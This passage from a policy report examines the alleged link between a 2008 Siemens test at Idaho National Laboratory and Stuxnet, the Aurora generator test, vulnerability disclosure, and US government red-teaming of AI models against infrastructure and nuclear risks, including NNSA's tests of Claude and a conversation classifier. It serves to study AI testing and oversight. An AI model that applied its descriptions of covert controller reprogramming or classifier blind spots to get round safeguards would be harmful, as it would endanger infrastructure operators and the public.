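The intelligence company Stratfor divided the work behind Stuxnet into technical intelligence about the Iranian plant, programming and testing, and human access to the site (*The U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Alliance*, 2011). The PCS 7 tests could have helped with only part of that work.

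Idaho's tests correspond most closely to the step in which Stuxnet moved from an ordinary computer to a controller. For that step, an attacker had to know how Siemens software loads a program into a controller, what checks the software makes and how to keep the change off the engineers' screens. INL planned to study very similar questions by trying to alter controllers undetected. If it succeeded, it would have learned at least one method in detail.

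But the attackers could have learned this in other ways. Langner took the worm apart with a staff of five, using Siemens controllers he had in Hamburg, and a government could have bought the same equipment. The *Times* article is inconsistent on this point, calling the controller's vulnerability "an open secret" but also referring to well-hidden holes. If Edwards is right and the vulnerability was an open secret, INL's findings would have been convenient for the attackers but hardly essential.

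The dates are also evidence that the tests did not start the project. In 2013 Symantec reported an earlier version of Stuxnet that was in circulation by November 2007 and interfered with the centrifuges' valves. Somebody had therefore worked out how to attack Siemens controllers before the company shipped anything to Idaho. The version that appeared in 2009 could still have drawn on the tests.

Testing PCS 7 could not have shown how Natanz was laid out. The attackers needed to know how Iran had grouped its centrifuges and connected them to the controllers. Otherwise, the worm would have missed its target or damaged other factories. Former officials told Gorman that the operation began by planting "beacons", programs that mapped the plant's computer systems from within. ProPublica, summarising later reporting by the *Times*, said that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 contributed significant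 intelligence about Iran's nuclear facilities.

The attackers also had to know what would break a centrifuge, and the seven targets in the Siemens test did not include one. An unnamed American expert told Broad and colleagues that Israel had tried the worm on centrifuges of the Iranian type. According to their article, this work took place at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. The United States had acquired some of the same machines when Libya gave up its nuclear programme, and held them at Oak Ridge.

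Somebody also had to carry the worm into the plant on a flash drive, and no laboratory test would have helped with that.

### How strong the evidence is

In the table, "documented" means a primary document, a named participant or published analysis of the code supports the claim. "Unnamed sources" means journalists attribute the claim to people they don't identify. "Inferred" means someone has drawn the claim from facts that have other possible explanations.

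| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| INL and Siemens worked together on a security test of PCS 7 in 2008 | Documented | Slides by Edwards and Stauffer; INL's confirmation |
| Stuxnet reprogrammed Siemens controllers and hid the changes | Documented | Code analysis by Falliere and colleagues |
| Stuxnet put 984 centrifuges out of action | Inferred | The same number in the code and in the inspectors' count |
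| The United States and Israel built Stuxnet | Unnamed sources | Officials who spoke to the *Times* and the *Journal* |
| INL helped the CIA study the Natanz control system | Unnamed sources | Former officials who spoke to Gorman |
| Findings from the 2008 test went into Stuxnet | Inferred | Timing, the same manufacturer and INL's place in the government |

The claim that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet is stronger than its grade might suggest, because two newspapers reported it in detail and it is consistent with the resources the attack required. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who had served in the Bush administration, considered the attribution credible but noted that it came from unattributed interviews (*Sanger Attributes Stuxnet to United States and Israel*, 2012). The allegation about the CIA and INL has much less support. The claim about the 2008 test is the weakest,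 and even the *Times* only hinted at it.

### One test, two possible uses

The Idaho case raises a dual-use problem because the same knowledge serves both defence and attack. To advise Siemens on stopping an intruder from secretly reprogramming a controller, INL first had to find out how an intruder might do it. An intelligence officer could use that finding against a foreign plant that had bought the same product, and Siemens might never know. Dark Reading's *Iranian Official Claims Siemens Partially Responsible For Stuxnet* raised this possibility but offered no evidence for it.

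INL's standard agreements protected vendors from public disclosure, but a promise not to publish doesn't by itself prevent a laboratory from sharing its findings with another agency. Secrecy can make such sharing harder to detect, because outsiders have no published findings to compare with a later attack. Government procedures for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret don't solve this problem unless an outsider can see how officials used them.

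DHS seemed to accept that it might give organisations with an offensive mission more information than it got back. Greg Schaffer, a senior DHS cybersecurity official, told KPBS that these organisations helped his department, but that it was up to them whether to share their work. DHS could therefore spend a year analysing a worm without being told whether another part of the government had written it.

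The arrangement can reasonably be defended, because Siemens wanted the test, its customers stood to benefit from the fixes, and a ban on learning how attacks work would make defensive testing impossible. Michael Assante, who had worked on the Aurora experiment at INL, also argued that slowing an Iranian nuclear weapons programme might justify the risks of a cyberweapon. But that argument supports Stuxnet and doesn't settle whether a vendor that volunteers for a defensive test should be told if its results may be used for something else.

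Suspicion alone harmed Siemens. Computerworld reported in 2011 that an Iranian general, Gholamreza Jalali, had accused the company of helping the United States and Israel. AI developers that lend unreleased models to government laboratories face a similar risk, because a test of what a model can do against a power grid may also show an intelligence agency how to use that capability.

INL's final report to Siemens, due in November 2008, would be the best place to start in settling whether the Idaho tests contributed to Stuxnet. If the report described none of the weaknesses that Stuxnet used, the theory in the *Times* would be much weaker. If it did describe them, that would suggest a connection but not prove one, since the attackers could have found the same weaknesses themselves. Proof would require dated records showing that INL or DHS passed the findings to the people building the worm,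 or an account from a named participant who saw it happen.

Confirming Gorman's claim would require different evidence, such as a CIA tasking order or funding record for work at INL on the Natanz controllers. The Siemens files might not mention that work even if they were released in full. The American Nuclear Society's *The code inside code; Cyber attacks against Iran* relays a report that the government divided the centrifuge testing among several DOE laboratories so that none could see the whole project. If so, some of the people who did the work may not know whether Gorman's claim is true.

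## Aurora and the case for withholding what cannot be patched, 2007 onwards

In March 2007, a year before Siemens began planning its test with Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by remote command in a test sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS gave utilities only part of what it had learned because it feared that publicity would help attackers before owners could protect their machines. The same worry is the best argument for withholding findings about what AI models can do to operational technology, where a repair may have to wait until the equipment is replaced. The strength of the argument depends on what an agency withholds and how soon somebody else would find it anyway.

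### The generator test

Perry Pederson, who became director of DHS's Control Systems Security Program in 2006, wanted a way to explain control-system security to policymakers who had no technical training. He recalled in Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014) that those who understood the physics "knew we were out to destroy a generator".

All the generators on an alternating-current grid have to turn in step. If a circuit breaker disconnects one, it starts to drift, and if the breaker closes again at the wrong moment, the grid wrenches the generator back into step. Engineers had long known that this could cause serious damage. INL demonstrated that someone could do it deliberately and remotely.

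INL first damaged a small motor in 2006. The full test used a 27-ton generator. It took place on 4 March 2007, according to a DHS report quoted by Peterson (2014). Control Global's *18 years later* (2025) describes how the test wrecked 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and destroyed the coupling between engine and generator. The cost was about $2.8 million, according to Computerworld's *New docs show DHS was more worried about critical infrastructure flaw*.

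The test didn't show how easily an outsider could reach the equipment. Pederson called the hack "fairly trivial", but only for someone with the right engineering background and access to a substation. Energy Central's *Do we still need to worry about a big cyberattack* argues that Aurora fell far short of showing that the grid is highly vulnerable. There was also a long argument about whether INL had switched off protective devices to get its result. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* denied in 2013 that INL had done so, and blamed the confusion on how little DHS had made public.

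### What DHS told the utilities

DHS approached the nuclear industry in February 2007, and in March it briefed a committee of NERC, the body that writes the grid's reliability standards. Barry Lawson, who represented the electric cooperatives on the committee, said in testimony for NRECA (2008) that DHS had strictly prohibited members from passing on even the unclassified information they received. He couldn't tell his own colleagues, let alone the cooperatives that owned the generators, until NERC sent out a list of protective measures on 21 June. The list didn't reveal the flaw the measures were supposed to fix.

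A DHS spokeswoman later said that rushing to share the information might have created a threat where none existed, according to Security Management's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity* (2009). NERC wasn't ready to spread it quickly anyway, because it had no system for alerting the industry. It compiled a contact list of roughly 1,800 owners, operators and users of the bulk power system only after Aurora.

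Tim Roxey, who led the private sector's work on Aurora, testified that DHS marked the material "For Official Use Only", a label for sensitive but unclassified information, because classifying it would have made it very difficult for the companies to act quickly (House Committee on Homeland Security, *To Secure the Electric Grid*, 2009). But Lawson told Congress in 2008 that information about Aurora was "still classified". Either some of it had a higher marking or he was using the word loosely.

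In late September 2007 the Associated Press obtained the DHS video of the test. The video too was marked "Official Use Only", according to a report quoted in *Staged Attack Causes Generator to Self-Destruct* (Schneier, 2007). CNN also broadcast footage, which showed a large machine shaking and pouring out smoke but didn't show which commands had caused this.

The House homeland security committee held its public hearing on Aurora about three weeks after CNN broadcast the leaked material, though members had received private briefings months earlier. Joseph McClelland of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) testified that the CNN story had prompted the commission to re-examine its power to deal with such threats.

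### Whether secrecy slowed the repairs

FERC's staff collected the best evidence of how utilities responded to Aurora. From February 2008 they interviewed 30 utilities, usually for six to eight hours each. FERC's chairman, Kelliher (2008), reported in *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cyber Security Threats* that almost every one had made progress but much work remained. Utilities had interpreted the threat in different ways, and all 30 asked for more technical information about the attack and how to stop it. But Dingell told the same hearing, in *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman*, that only two or three of the 30 had dealt with Aurora adequately.

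The nuclear industry's experience suggests that secrecy was not the only obstacle to repairs. Nuclear operators were under the same restrictions, yet Roxey testified that they had completed the first round of measures by 20 September 2007, three months after starting. Langevin (2008), in *Statement of James R. Langevin*, attributed the difference to regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could impose requirements on its plants, whereas NERC's advice to other utilities was voluntary.

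The nuclear plants also had more help. There were only 65 sites, and each had a contact who joined weekly meetings with a technical team that included people from INL and DHS. An ordinary utility got a list of measures and had to work out the reasons for itself. The nuclear case suggests that a vulnerability can be kept secret and still be fixed quickly if the engineers who have to fix it are told about it. But the industry reported its own success, and Weiss maintains in *What is Aurora and why is it a risk to grid reliability* that the industry's security guidance doesn't address Aurora.

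Figures for the rest of the grid were unreliable. NERC testified in October 2007 that utilities covering about 75% of the transmission grid had replied to a survey and had made the changes or were making them. Langevin's committee later found that NERC sent the survey two days after that testimony. FERC tried to get better information by ordering utilities to report, but commenters questioned whether it could keep their answers confidential. FERC put the order on hold and conducted the voluntary interviews instead, so worries about secrecy also delayed the checking.

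NERC sent a fuller alert, with detailed engineering data, on 13 October 2010, more than three years after its first notice. Utilities could also consult a restricted technical library. NERC (2010) required them to report progress every six months until they had finished.

That should have helped if missing information was the main problem. But in 2013 an article in Power Magazine counted only two utilities installing the hardware it described as necessary. The devices cost less than a few thousand dollars each, and a small utility with 20 substations might need between 10 and 80. The article suggested that one reason for the delay was that NERC's advice could bring more of a utility's equipment under rules that auditors enforce. Its writers were working on trials of the hardware, so they had reason to want more of it installed. A congressional survey published that year by Senator Markey's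 office found more generally that most utilities followed mandatory security standards but not NERC's voluntary recommendations.

Restricted handling clearly delayed some utilities by three months at the start, and it left engineers unsure what they were defending against. It probably doesn't explain most of the delay over the following six years, because installing the fix was voluntary and many owners didn't do it.

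In 2014 DHS released much of the file, apparently by accident. Scott Ainslie had asked for records on Operation Aurora, an unrelated series of attacks on Google and other companies. According to Waltman's *Aurora*, DHS sent him a video and 840 pages about the generator test. Peterson pointed out that most of the pages were repetitive weekly progress reports, but Utility Dive reported that they also gave the locations of sensitive infrastructure. Pederson couldn't tell whether the release was deliberate, and hoped it would make owners look at the problem again. Any such effect was modest. In 2025 Joe Weiss, who co-wrote the Power Magazine article, was still complaining in Control Global about a "continuing lack of understanding". He listed several incidents that he considers Aurora events, but connected none of them to the released papers.

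### Equipment that keeps its flaws

Fixing the Aurora vulnerability required new hardware, whereas an office computer can often download a patch overnight. Even where a software patch exists, an industrial operator may have to shut down a process to install it. NIST's 2023 guide gives the lifetime of office technology as three to five years and that of operational technology as 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer.

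Many of the flaws come from a product's design rather than from programming mistakes. A controller may obey any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it, because its designers assumed that only trusted people would be on the network. Security researchers call such products "insecure by design". The manufacturer can't simply patch the problem if the plant's other equipment relies on the same unprotected commands.

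Dale Peterson, whose company Digital Bond specialised in control-system security, decided that quiet reporting wasn't changing this. In January 2012 his Project Basecamp published flaws in widely used controllers from several manufacturers without notifying them first. The team also released attack modules for Metasploit, a free hacking toolkit, so that engineers could show their managers how weak the products were, though anyone else could use the modules too.

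Some manufacturers then improved their products. Rockwell Automation issued new firmware for some of its controllers, and Schneider Electric removed services that intruders could have reached with built-in passwords. These changes didn't protect plants that couldn't install them, and the industry went on selling controllers that accepted commands over the network without checking who sent them.

Ten years later the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a set of 56 flaws in products from ten manufacturers. The name continues the mountaineering theme, as the Khumbu Icefall is the next stage after Everest's base camp. Forescout was more cautious than Peterson and coordinated the disclosure with CISA and the manufacturers, whose responses varied. Phoenix Contact said it had designed its older controllers for closed networks and told customers to keep them there. That is reasonable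 advice for a plant with a well-protected network, but it doesn't fix the flaws in the controllers.

Neither case settles the argument about disclosure. Basecamp led manufacturers to release some fixes, and ICEFALL showed how many similar products remained in use a decade later. Owners of old equipment gained least, because they learned of a problem they often couldn't remove.

### When publication helps defenders

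Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe described the general form of this problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), asking when publishing AI research does more to prevent misuse than to assist it. The answer depends partly on how much attackers gain, which is less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. It also depends on what defenders can do with the same knowledge, given their resources for finding a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it spreads.

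Ordinary software is relatively easy to fix at scale because one company can send a patch to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned AI researchers against adopting the norms of software security, where disclosure often favours defence, without checking that the same conditions apply.

Industrial equipment often cannot be patched quickly. Suppose a government laboratory finds that an AI model can take over a common water-plant controller, and the manufacturer has no patch. Attackers could use the details as soon as they were published, while owners would have to wait for a maintenance shutdown or for the money to replace the device. Kelliher made essentially this argument in 2008, when he warned that the normal process for setting grid standards would publicise both the weakness and the remedy before utilities had time to act.

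The flaw, the method and the success rate in the laboratory's report should not all be treated alike, though. The flaw is the particular weakness in the controller. The method is the sequence of steps that exploits it, which might also work on other products. The success rate is how often the model's attack succeeded.

The case for withholding is strongest for a working method, because a method saves the attacker the most labour and may outlast any single flaw. The case is also strong for an unpatched flaw, but owners need to know which device is affected and how to shield it, even if the public doesn't. NERC's first Aurora notice went wrong partly because it gave engineers instructions without the reasons for them.

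A success rate helps an attacker much less than the method would, as in the Northfield example, but defenders and legislators can use it to decide how urgently to act. The leaked Aurora video was close to a published result without a method, and it led FERC to re-examine its powers.

There are two reasonable objections to publishing test results. Knowing that an attack is possible can itself be a clue, as Aurora might have been to an engineer who hadn't thought of using a breaker as a weapon. Criminals could also use a score to choose an AI model. Both objections have some merit when a result is surprising or a model is unreleased, and a laboratory could address them by describing the target broadly or waiting to name the model. They are weaker once a model is on sale, because criminals can try it for themselves.

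### How long a secret is worth keeping

Withholding a flaw protects equipment only until someone else discovers it. Governments consider the chance of such a discovery in equities processes, where they decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence use. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure that chance.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits for flaws the software's makers had not known about, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a secret stockpile in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software to estimate that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two parties within a year.

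The samples help explain the difference. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that somebody had kept secret, while Herr and colleagues studied reported flaws in products that many researchers were searching. Neither sample consisted of flaws in industrial controllers.

A simple model shows why the rediscovery rate matters. Suppose a flaw affects every unit of a controller that lasts 20 years, the units' ages are spread evenly, and replacements don't have the flaw. After *t* years, the share of units still exposed is 1 − *t*/20. If the chance that someone else finds the flaw is *r* each year, the chance it is still secret is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table uses *r* = 0.06, which is RAND's figure rounded up, and *r* = 0.5, a hypothetical value from neither study for a world where flaws have become much easier to find.

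| Years since discovery | Equipment still exposed | Chance someone else has found the flaw, *r* = 0.06 | Chance someone else has found the flaw, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 6% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 27% | 97% |
| 10 | 50% | 46% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 25% | 60% | More than 99.9% |

At the lower rate, the secret has an even chance of lasting about 11 years, by which time more than half of the equipment is gone. At the higher rate, it has an even chance of lasting one year, when 95% of the equipment is still in place.

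Total exposure over the 20 years is a more useful comparison. Each unit has an average of ten years left in service. About 6.9 of those years pass before anyone else finds the flaw if *r* = 0.06, about 3.5 if *r* = 0.2 (the top of the range that Herr and colleagues gave), and about 1.3 if *r* = 0.5.

These numbers also determine how much equipment owners would have to shield for publication to be the better choice. This assumes that publication immediately informs every attacker and leads some owners to shield their equipment at once, and that no owner does anything under secrecy. Publication then leaves less equipment exposed to informed attackers if owners shield more than 69% of it at *r* = 0.06, or more than 13% at *r* = 0.5.

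Aurora suggests that even 13% isn't guaranteed. If Dingell was right, between 7% and 10% of the utilities that FERC interviewed had protected themselves adequately after 15 months. But they were responding to a vague, voluntary notice, so we can't infer from that figure what they would have done with full details or under an order. The model also leaves out the compromise of telling owners privately, which provides some of the protection without informing every attacker. That works only if the owners get enough detail to act on and the notice doesn't leak.

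### Whether AI has made the old rates obsolete

The data in both 2017 studies end in 2016, before language models could search code for flaws. By August 2025, automated systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, were finding flaws planted by the organisers as well as 18 real ones. In tests since then by the UK AI Security Institute, newer models have completed long attacks that earlier models couldn't. These advances have probably changed the rate of rediscovery.

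That doesn't establish a rate of 0.5. A model that searches open-source code well may do worse with a controller whose manufacturer doesn't publish its software, and the researcher may need to buy the device. AI can also help defenders, and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is meant to speed up repairs, though it can't shorten the time a pump controller that has no fix stays in use.

Some industrial flaws may never have had a rediscovery rate as low as RAND's, because the flaws that are hardest to patch are sometimes also the easiest to find again. Anyone who reads the manual for an insecure-by-design controller may notice that the controller doesn't require a password. Aurora was hardly obscure either. According to Control Global, a 2006 conference paper had already covered the out-of-phase problem.

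When a government discovers a flaw by testing an AI model, others may find it too. Once the developer releases the model, thousands of people can point it at the same equipment, and some may get the same result with little skill of their own. Two laboratories using similar models are also likely to find similar flaws. For such a flaw, the 2017 averages matter less than the model's release date and how well its safeguards hold. If the release is three months away, an agency that withholds the finding may have about three months, rather than 11 years, to warn owners privately.

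## Governments order tests of AI against infrastructure, 2023 to 2025

An agency can warn infrastructure owners before a model's release only if it has already tested the model. Such testing became a federal task in the United States on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which listed threats to critical infrastructure among the things to test for. But over the next two years, the government's instructions focused on nuclear weapons and general hacking, and the best-documented public test on a copy of a plant came from a voluntary project between a laboratory and a company.

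### What Order 14110 asked of the Energy Department

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until late July 2024, to plan AI testbeds and tools for evaluating models. The department also had to carry out the plan as far as the law and its budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to work on models somewhat more capable than those that existed at the time.

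The word "outputs" suits the chatbots of 2023. It clearly covers written instructions for opening a substation's circuit breakers. It fits less naturally when an agent logs in and opens the breakers itself, though a laboratory could reasonably count the agent's commands as outputs.

The order allowed the Energy Department to do this work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". A rule like that would have eased some of the suspicion about the Siemens test at Idaho National Laboratory, although outsiders would still have had no way to check that officials followed it. The order defined a testbed as a facility for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing", so its drafters don't seem to have assumed that all the testing would be secret. But the paragraph on the Energy Department didn't require it to publish results.

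Another part of the order used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to require reports from developers of the largest models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on finding software flaws and writing exploits for them, or on using software to "influence real or virtual events", a phrase broad enough to include operating a breaker or a pump. This part of the order didn't require developers to run such tests, so a company that had never tried its model on a control system had no results of that kind to report.

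The order dealt separately with AI that infrastructure companies install. It gave the federal agency responsible for each sector 90 days to assess how using AI might expose the sector to failures and attacks, and required the agency to repeat the assessment every year. CESER did this for energy, and DOE released a summary on 29 April 2024. The summary reviewed possible benefits and risks but didn't report a test of any model. It considered attackers as well as installed AI, including what attackers might do with public data about the sector. The Government Accountability Office criticised the instructions agencies had used for the sector assessments in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (December 2024).

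### How the 2024 memorandum divided the work

Order 14110 had also called for a memorandum on AI and national security. On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which divided the testing of new models among several agencies. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, became the main contact for developers, who could choose whether to take part.

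| Risk | Who would test | Classified? | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, models acting on their own | CAISI | No | Test at least two models before release by late April 2025 |
| Use of AI to speed up offensive cyber operations | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Yes | Build the capability by late February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | DOE, through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Partly | Seek to build the capability by late February 2025; finish first evaluations by late April |
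| Biological and chemical weapons, using classified information | DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI | Yes | Plan the tests by late May 2025; start a DOE pilot project by late July |

The memorandum assigned hacking tests to both CAISI and the NSA, describing the NSA's as complementary. One likely reason for having both is that the NSA could compare a model's work with attack methods it can't discuss outside the government. In 2026, Order 14409 returned to the idea of a classified cyber test.

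The testing provisions didn't require any agency to publish a score, even for unclassified tests. CAISI had to give its findings to the president's national security adviser, the developer and, where appropriate, other agencies. It had to send the president a summary at least once a year, and DOE had to send him a similar summary of the nuclear tests. Any agency that completed a test had to share the results with CAISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. CAISI also had to issue guidance for developers on how to test their models.

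The memorandum's testing provisions left out the order's instruction to evaluate threats to critical infrastructure and energy security, and they assigned the Department of Energy (DOE) nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological testing. The department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) described its role in much the same way, adding only that it would help coordinate assessments of "other threats". An attack on a power grid would presumably have counted as a cyber risk, and testing for cyber risks was assigned to CAISI and the NSA, but the copies of substations and water plants were at DOE's laboratories. The memorandum also mentioned critical infrastructure when it asked for guidance on AI security, but that request concerned weaknesses in the AI that infrastructure companies use.

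This gap matters because a general hacking test can stop short of the physical process. DOE kept its broader instruction under Order 14110 until January 2025, so the gap was only partial before then.

Safeguards against misuse of the results also varied between tests. The White House wanted precautions so that nobody would misconstrue the chemical and biological tests as "offensive capability development", but it attached no such condition to the NSA's cyber tests. The order's requirement to work solely to guard against threats applied to DOE's tools and a Department of Homeland Security study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not to the NSA's tests.

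### A taskforce to connect the agencies

On 20 November 2024 the Commerce Department announced a body that could have closed the gap. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* introduced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with CAISI in the chair. Its first members were:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
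- DOE, with ten national laboratories;
- CISA and the rest of the Department of Homeland Security;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The list of subjects again included critical infrastructure, alongside nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. The members were to work together to develop new evaluation methods and run red-teaming exercises. This gave CAISI, which had the relationships with developers, regular contact with the laboratories that had industrial equipment.

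Pacific Northwest, which runs the model water treatment plant, was one of the ten laboratories. It sent Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI. Baweja said the taskforce would let experts evaluate models before deployment and determine "what risks, if any" the models posed to the public, according to PNNL (2024).

Neither announcement named a model, a target or a date for a first exercise. According to NIST, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, but its growth isn't evidence that it had completed any tests.

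### The nuclear agency and Claude

The memorandum's arrangements for nuclear testing built on an existing pilot. In April 2024 the NNSA, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, had begun red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in such an environment. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

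The testers wanted to know whether the model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. To judge its answers on weapon design, they have to know the correct ones, which are often "restricted data", a legal category of nuclear weapons information protected under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The questions can be sensitive too, because a well-chosen list would show someone designing a weapon which problems are hard. A company whose staff lack the right clearances can't write or grade such a test.

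The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency drew on a year of red-teaming to write the list, and prepared it at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations in roughly the way a spam filter labels email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the result on 21 August 2025.

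The NNSA couldn't show Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic couldn't show the NNSA its users' private conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which would leave only about 80 benign ones in a set of 300. Even with no false alarms on 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%. In real traffic, where nearly every conversation is harmless, even a much lower rate could produce more false alarms than real catches.

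The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East after Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's traffic. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

These figures describe how well the classifier sorted invented prompts. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published what the red-teaming found about the models themselves, so the public does not know whether Claude 3 Sonnet could have helped anyone build a bomb. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the company's assurances "security theater" and argued that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. That may be right, though a model could conceivably also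 help by explaining and combining public material. The NNSA's findings, which might answer the question, are secret.

The case shows that an agency can test a commercial model on classified questions and still give the developer something useful, but doing the same for power grids would be harder. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to design a warhead, whereas engineers and security staff ask how to reprogram a controller as part of their jobs, so a list of warning signs would catch many legitimate users. A filter on one company's model also doesn't help a utility that owns a vulnerable controller. As the Aurora episode showed, the utility needs to be told which device is affected, and the nuclear arrangement had no equivalent party to inform.

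### What survived January 2025

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the order's requirements that DOE build tools for evaluating infrastructure threats and that developers report their test results. DOE's deadline had passed six months earlier, so the revocation did not necessarily affect any tools that already existed, but DOE was no longer under an order to keep developing them.

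Much of the other work continued. The October memorandum was a separate document, TRAINS kept adding members, and the NNSA still worked with Anthropic. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the civilian institute would be renamed CAISI (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It stayed within NIST and remained industry's main contact for testing (NIST slides, 2025).

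The AI Safety Institute's remit narrowed in some respects and widened in others when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under Biden's memorandum, its tests could also address discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. On paper, the change made little difference to testing for attacks on infrastructure such as water plants, because both versions of the remit included cybersecurity and neither named infrastructure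 attacks as a priority.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, kept CAISI in the leading role. It recommended that the centre evaluate frontier models for national security risks with their developers and with agencies that had expertise in cyber and weapons risks. It also recommended that CAISI examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other weaknesses. Of the two recommendations, only the second named critical infrastructure, but it again concerned AI that American companies might install. Unlike the 2024 memorandum, the plan set no deadlines for the tests.

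### Public tests by the end of 2025

The government published some results in this period. In late 2024 CAISI, under its earlier name, issued joint reports with the UK AI Security Institute on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The tests included hacking exercises, but none used a copy of an industrial plant.

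The clearest public test of AI against critical infrastructure was PNNL's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025, led by Loc Truong and Kristopher Willis. It combined several elements that Order 14110 had called for: a commercial AI model, a national laboratory and a working model of critical infrastructure. But Anthropic presented it as research into faster defensive exercises and didn't connect it with the order, the memorandum or TRAINS. Anthropic's undated account mentions the Genesis Mission, a DOE research programme that began in November 2025, so it must have been published some months after the test.

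Officials would have needed a success rate as well as PNNL's estimate of the time saved to evaluate the threat. Agencies may have collected such figures in 2025 without publishing them, since the NSA's tests were classified from the start and CAISI could keep its results within the government.

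## What developers and government laboratories agree to, 2024 to 2026

Both the Biden and Trump administrations let developers decide whether the government could test an unreleased model. Developers therefore negotiate the terms of access individually with agencies. By May 2026, five leading developers had agreements with CAISI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and 22 other organisations had signed memoranda with DOE. The public announcements cover when CAISI's testers can get a model, but not who may publish the results or on what terms a developer can withdraw.

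### Four legal forms

An agency that makes an ordinary purchase gets much the same model as other customers, including its safeguards, unless it negotiates something different. The purchase lets testers try a released model but not an unreleased one.

In work for others, which DOE now calls strategic partnership projects, an outside customer pays a federal laboratory to do a job with the laboratory's staff and equipment. A developer could pay a laboratory to test whether its new model can attack a copy of a substation, and the contract would specify who gets the data. The drawback is that the laboratory would be testing its own customer's model.

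A memorandum of understanding sets out what two parties intend to do together. Many create few enforceable duties, though that depends on the wording. They often leave money, equipment and ownership to later contracts.

Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, authorizes cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, services, facilities or equipment to a joint research project, but it can't give its partner money. The partner can contribute any of these, as well as money. The statute excludes procurement contracts, so an agency can't use a CRADA simply to buy a model. A contractor that runs a laboratory, as at Idaho or Pacific Northwest, normally has to submit the agreement to the laboratory's parent agency, which has 30 days to approve it,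 reject it or ask for changes.

A company can keep an invention that its own employees made alone, but it normally gives the government a free, permanent licence to use it "for research or other Government purposes". If laboratory staff helped make the invention, the company can choose an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use, and the government keeps the right to use it. The statute doesn't limit "Government purposes" to defence, so a company with Siemens's problem, whose defensive test might also have helped an attacker, would need to negotiate a separate restriction.

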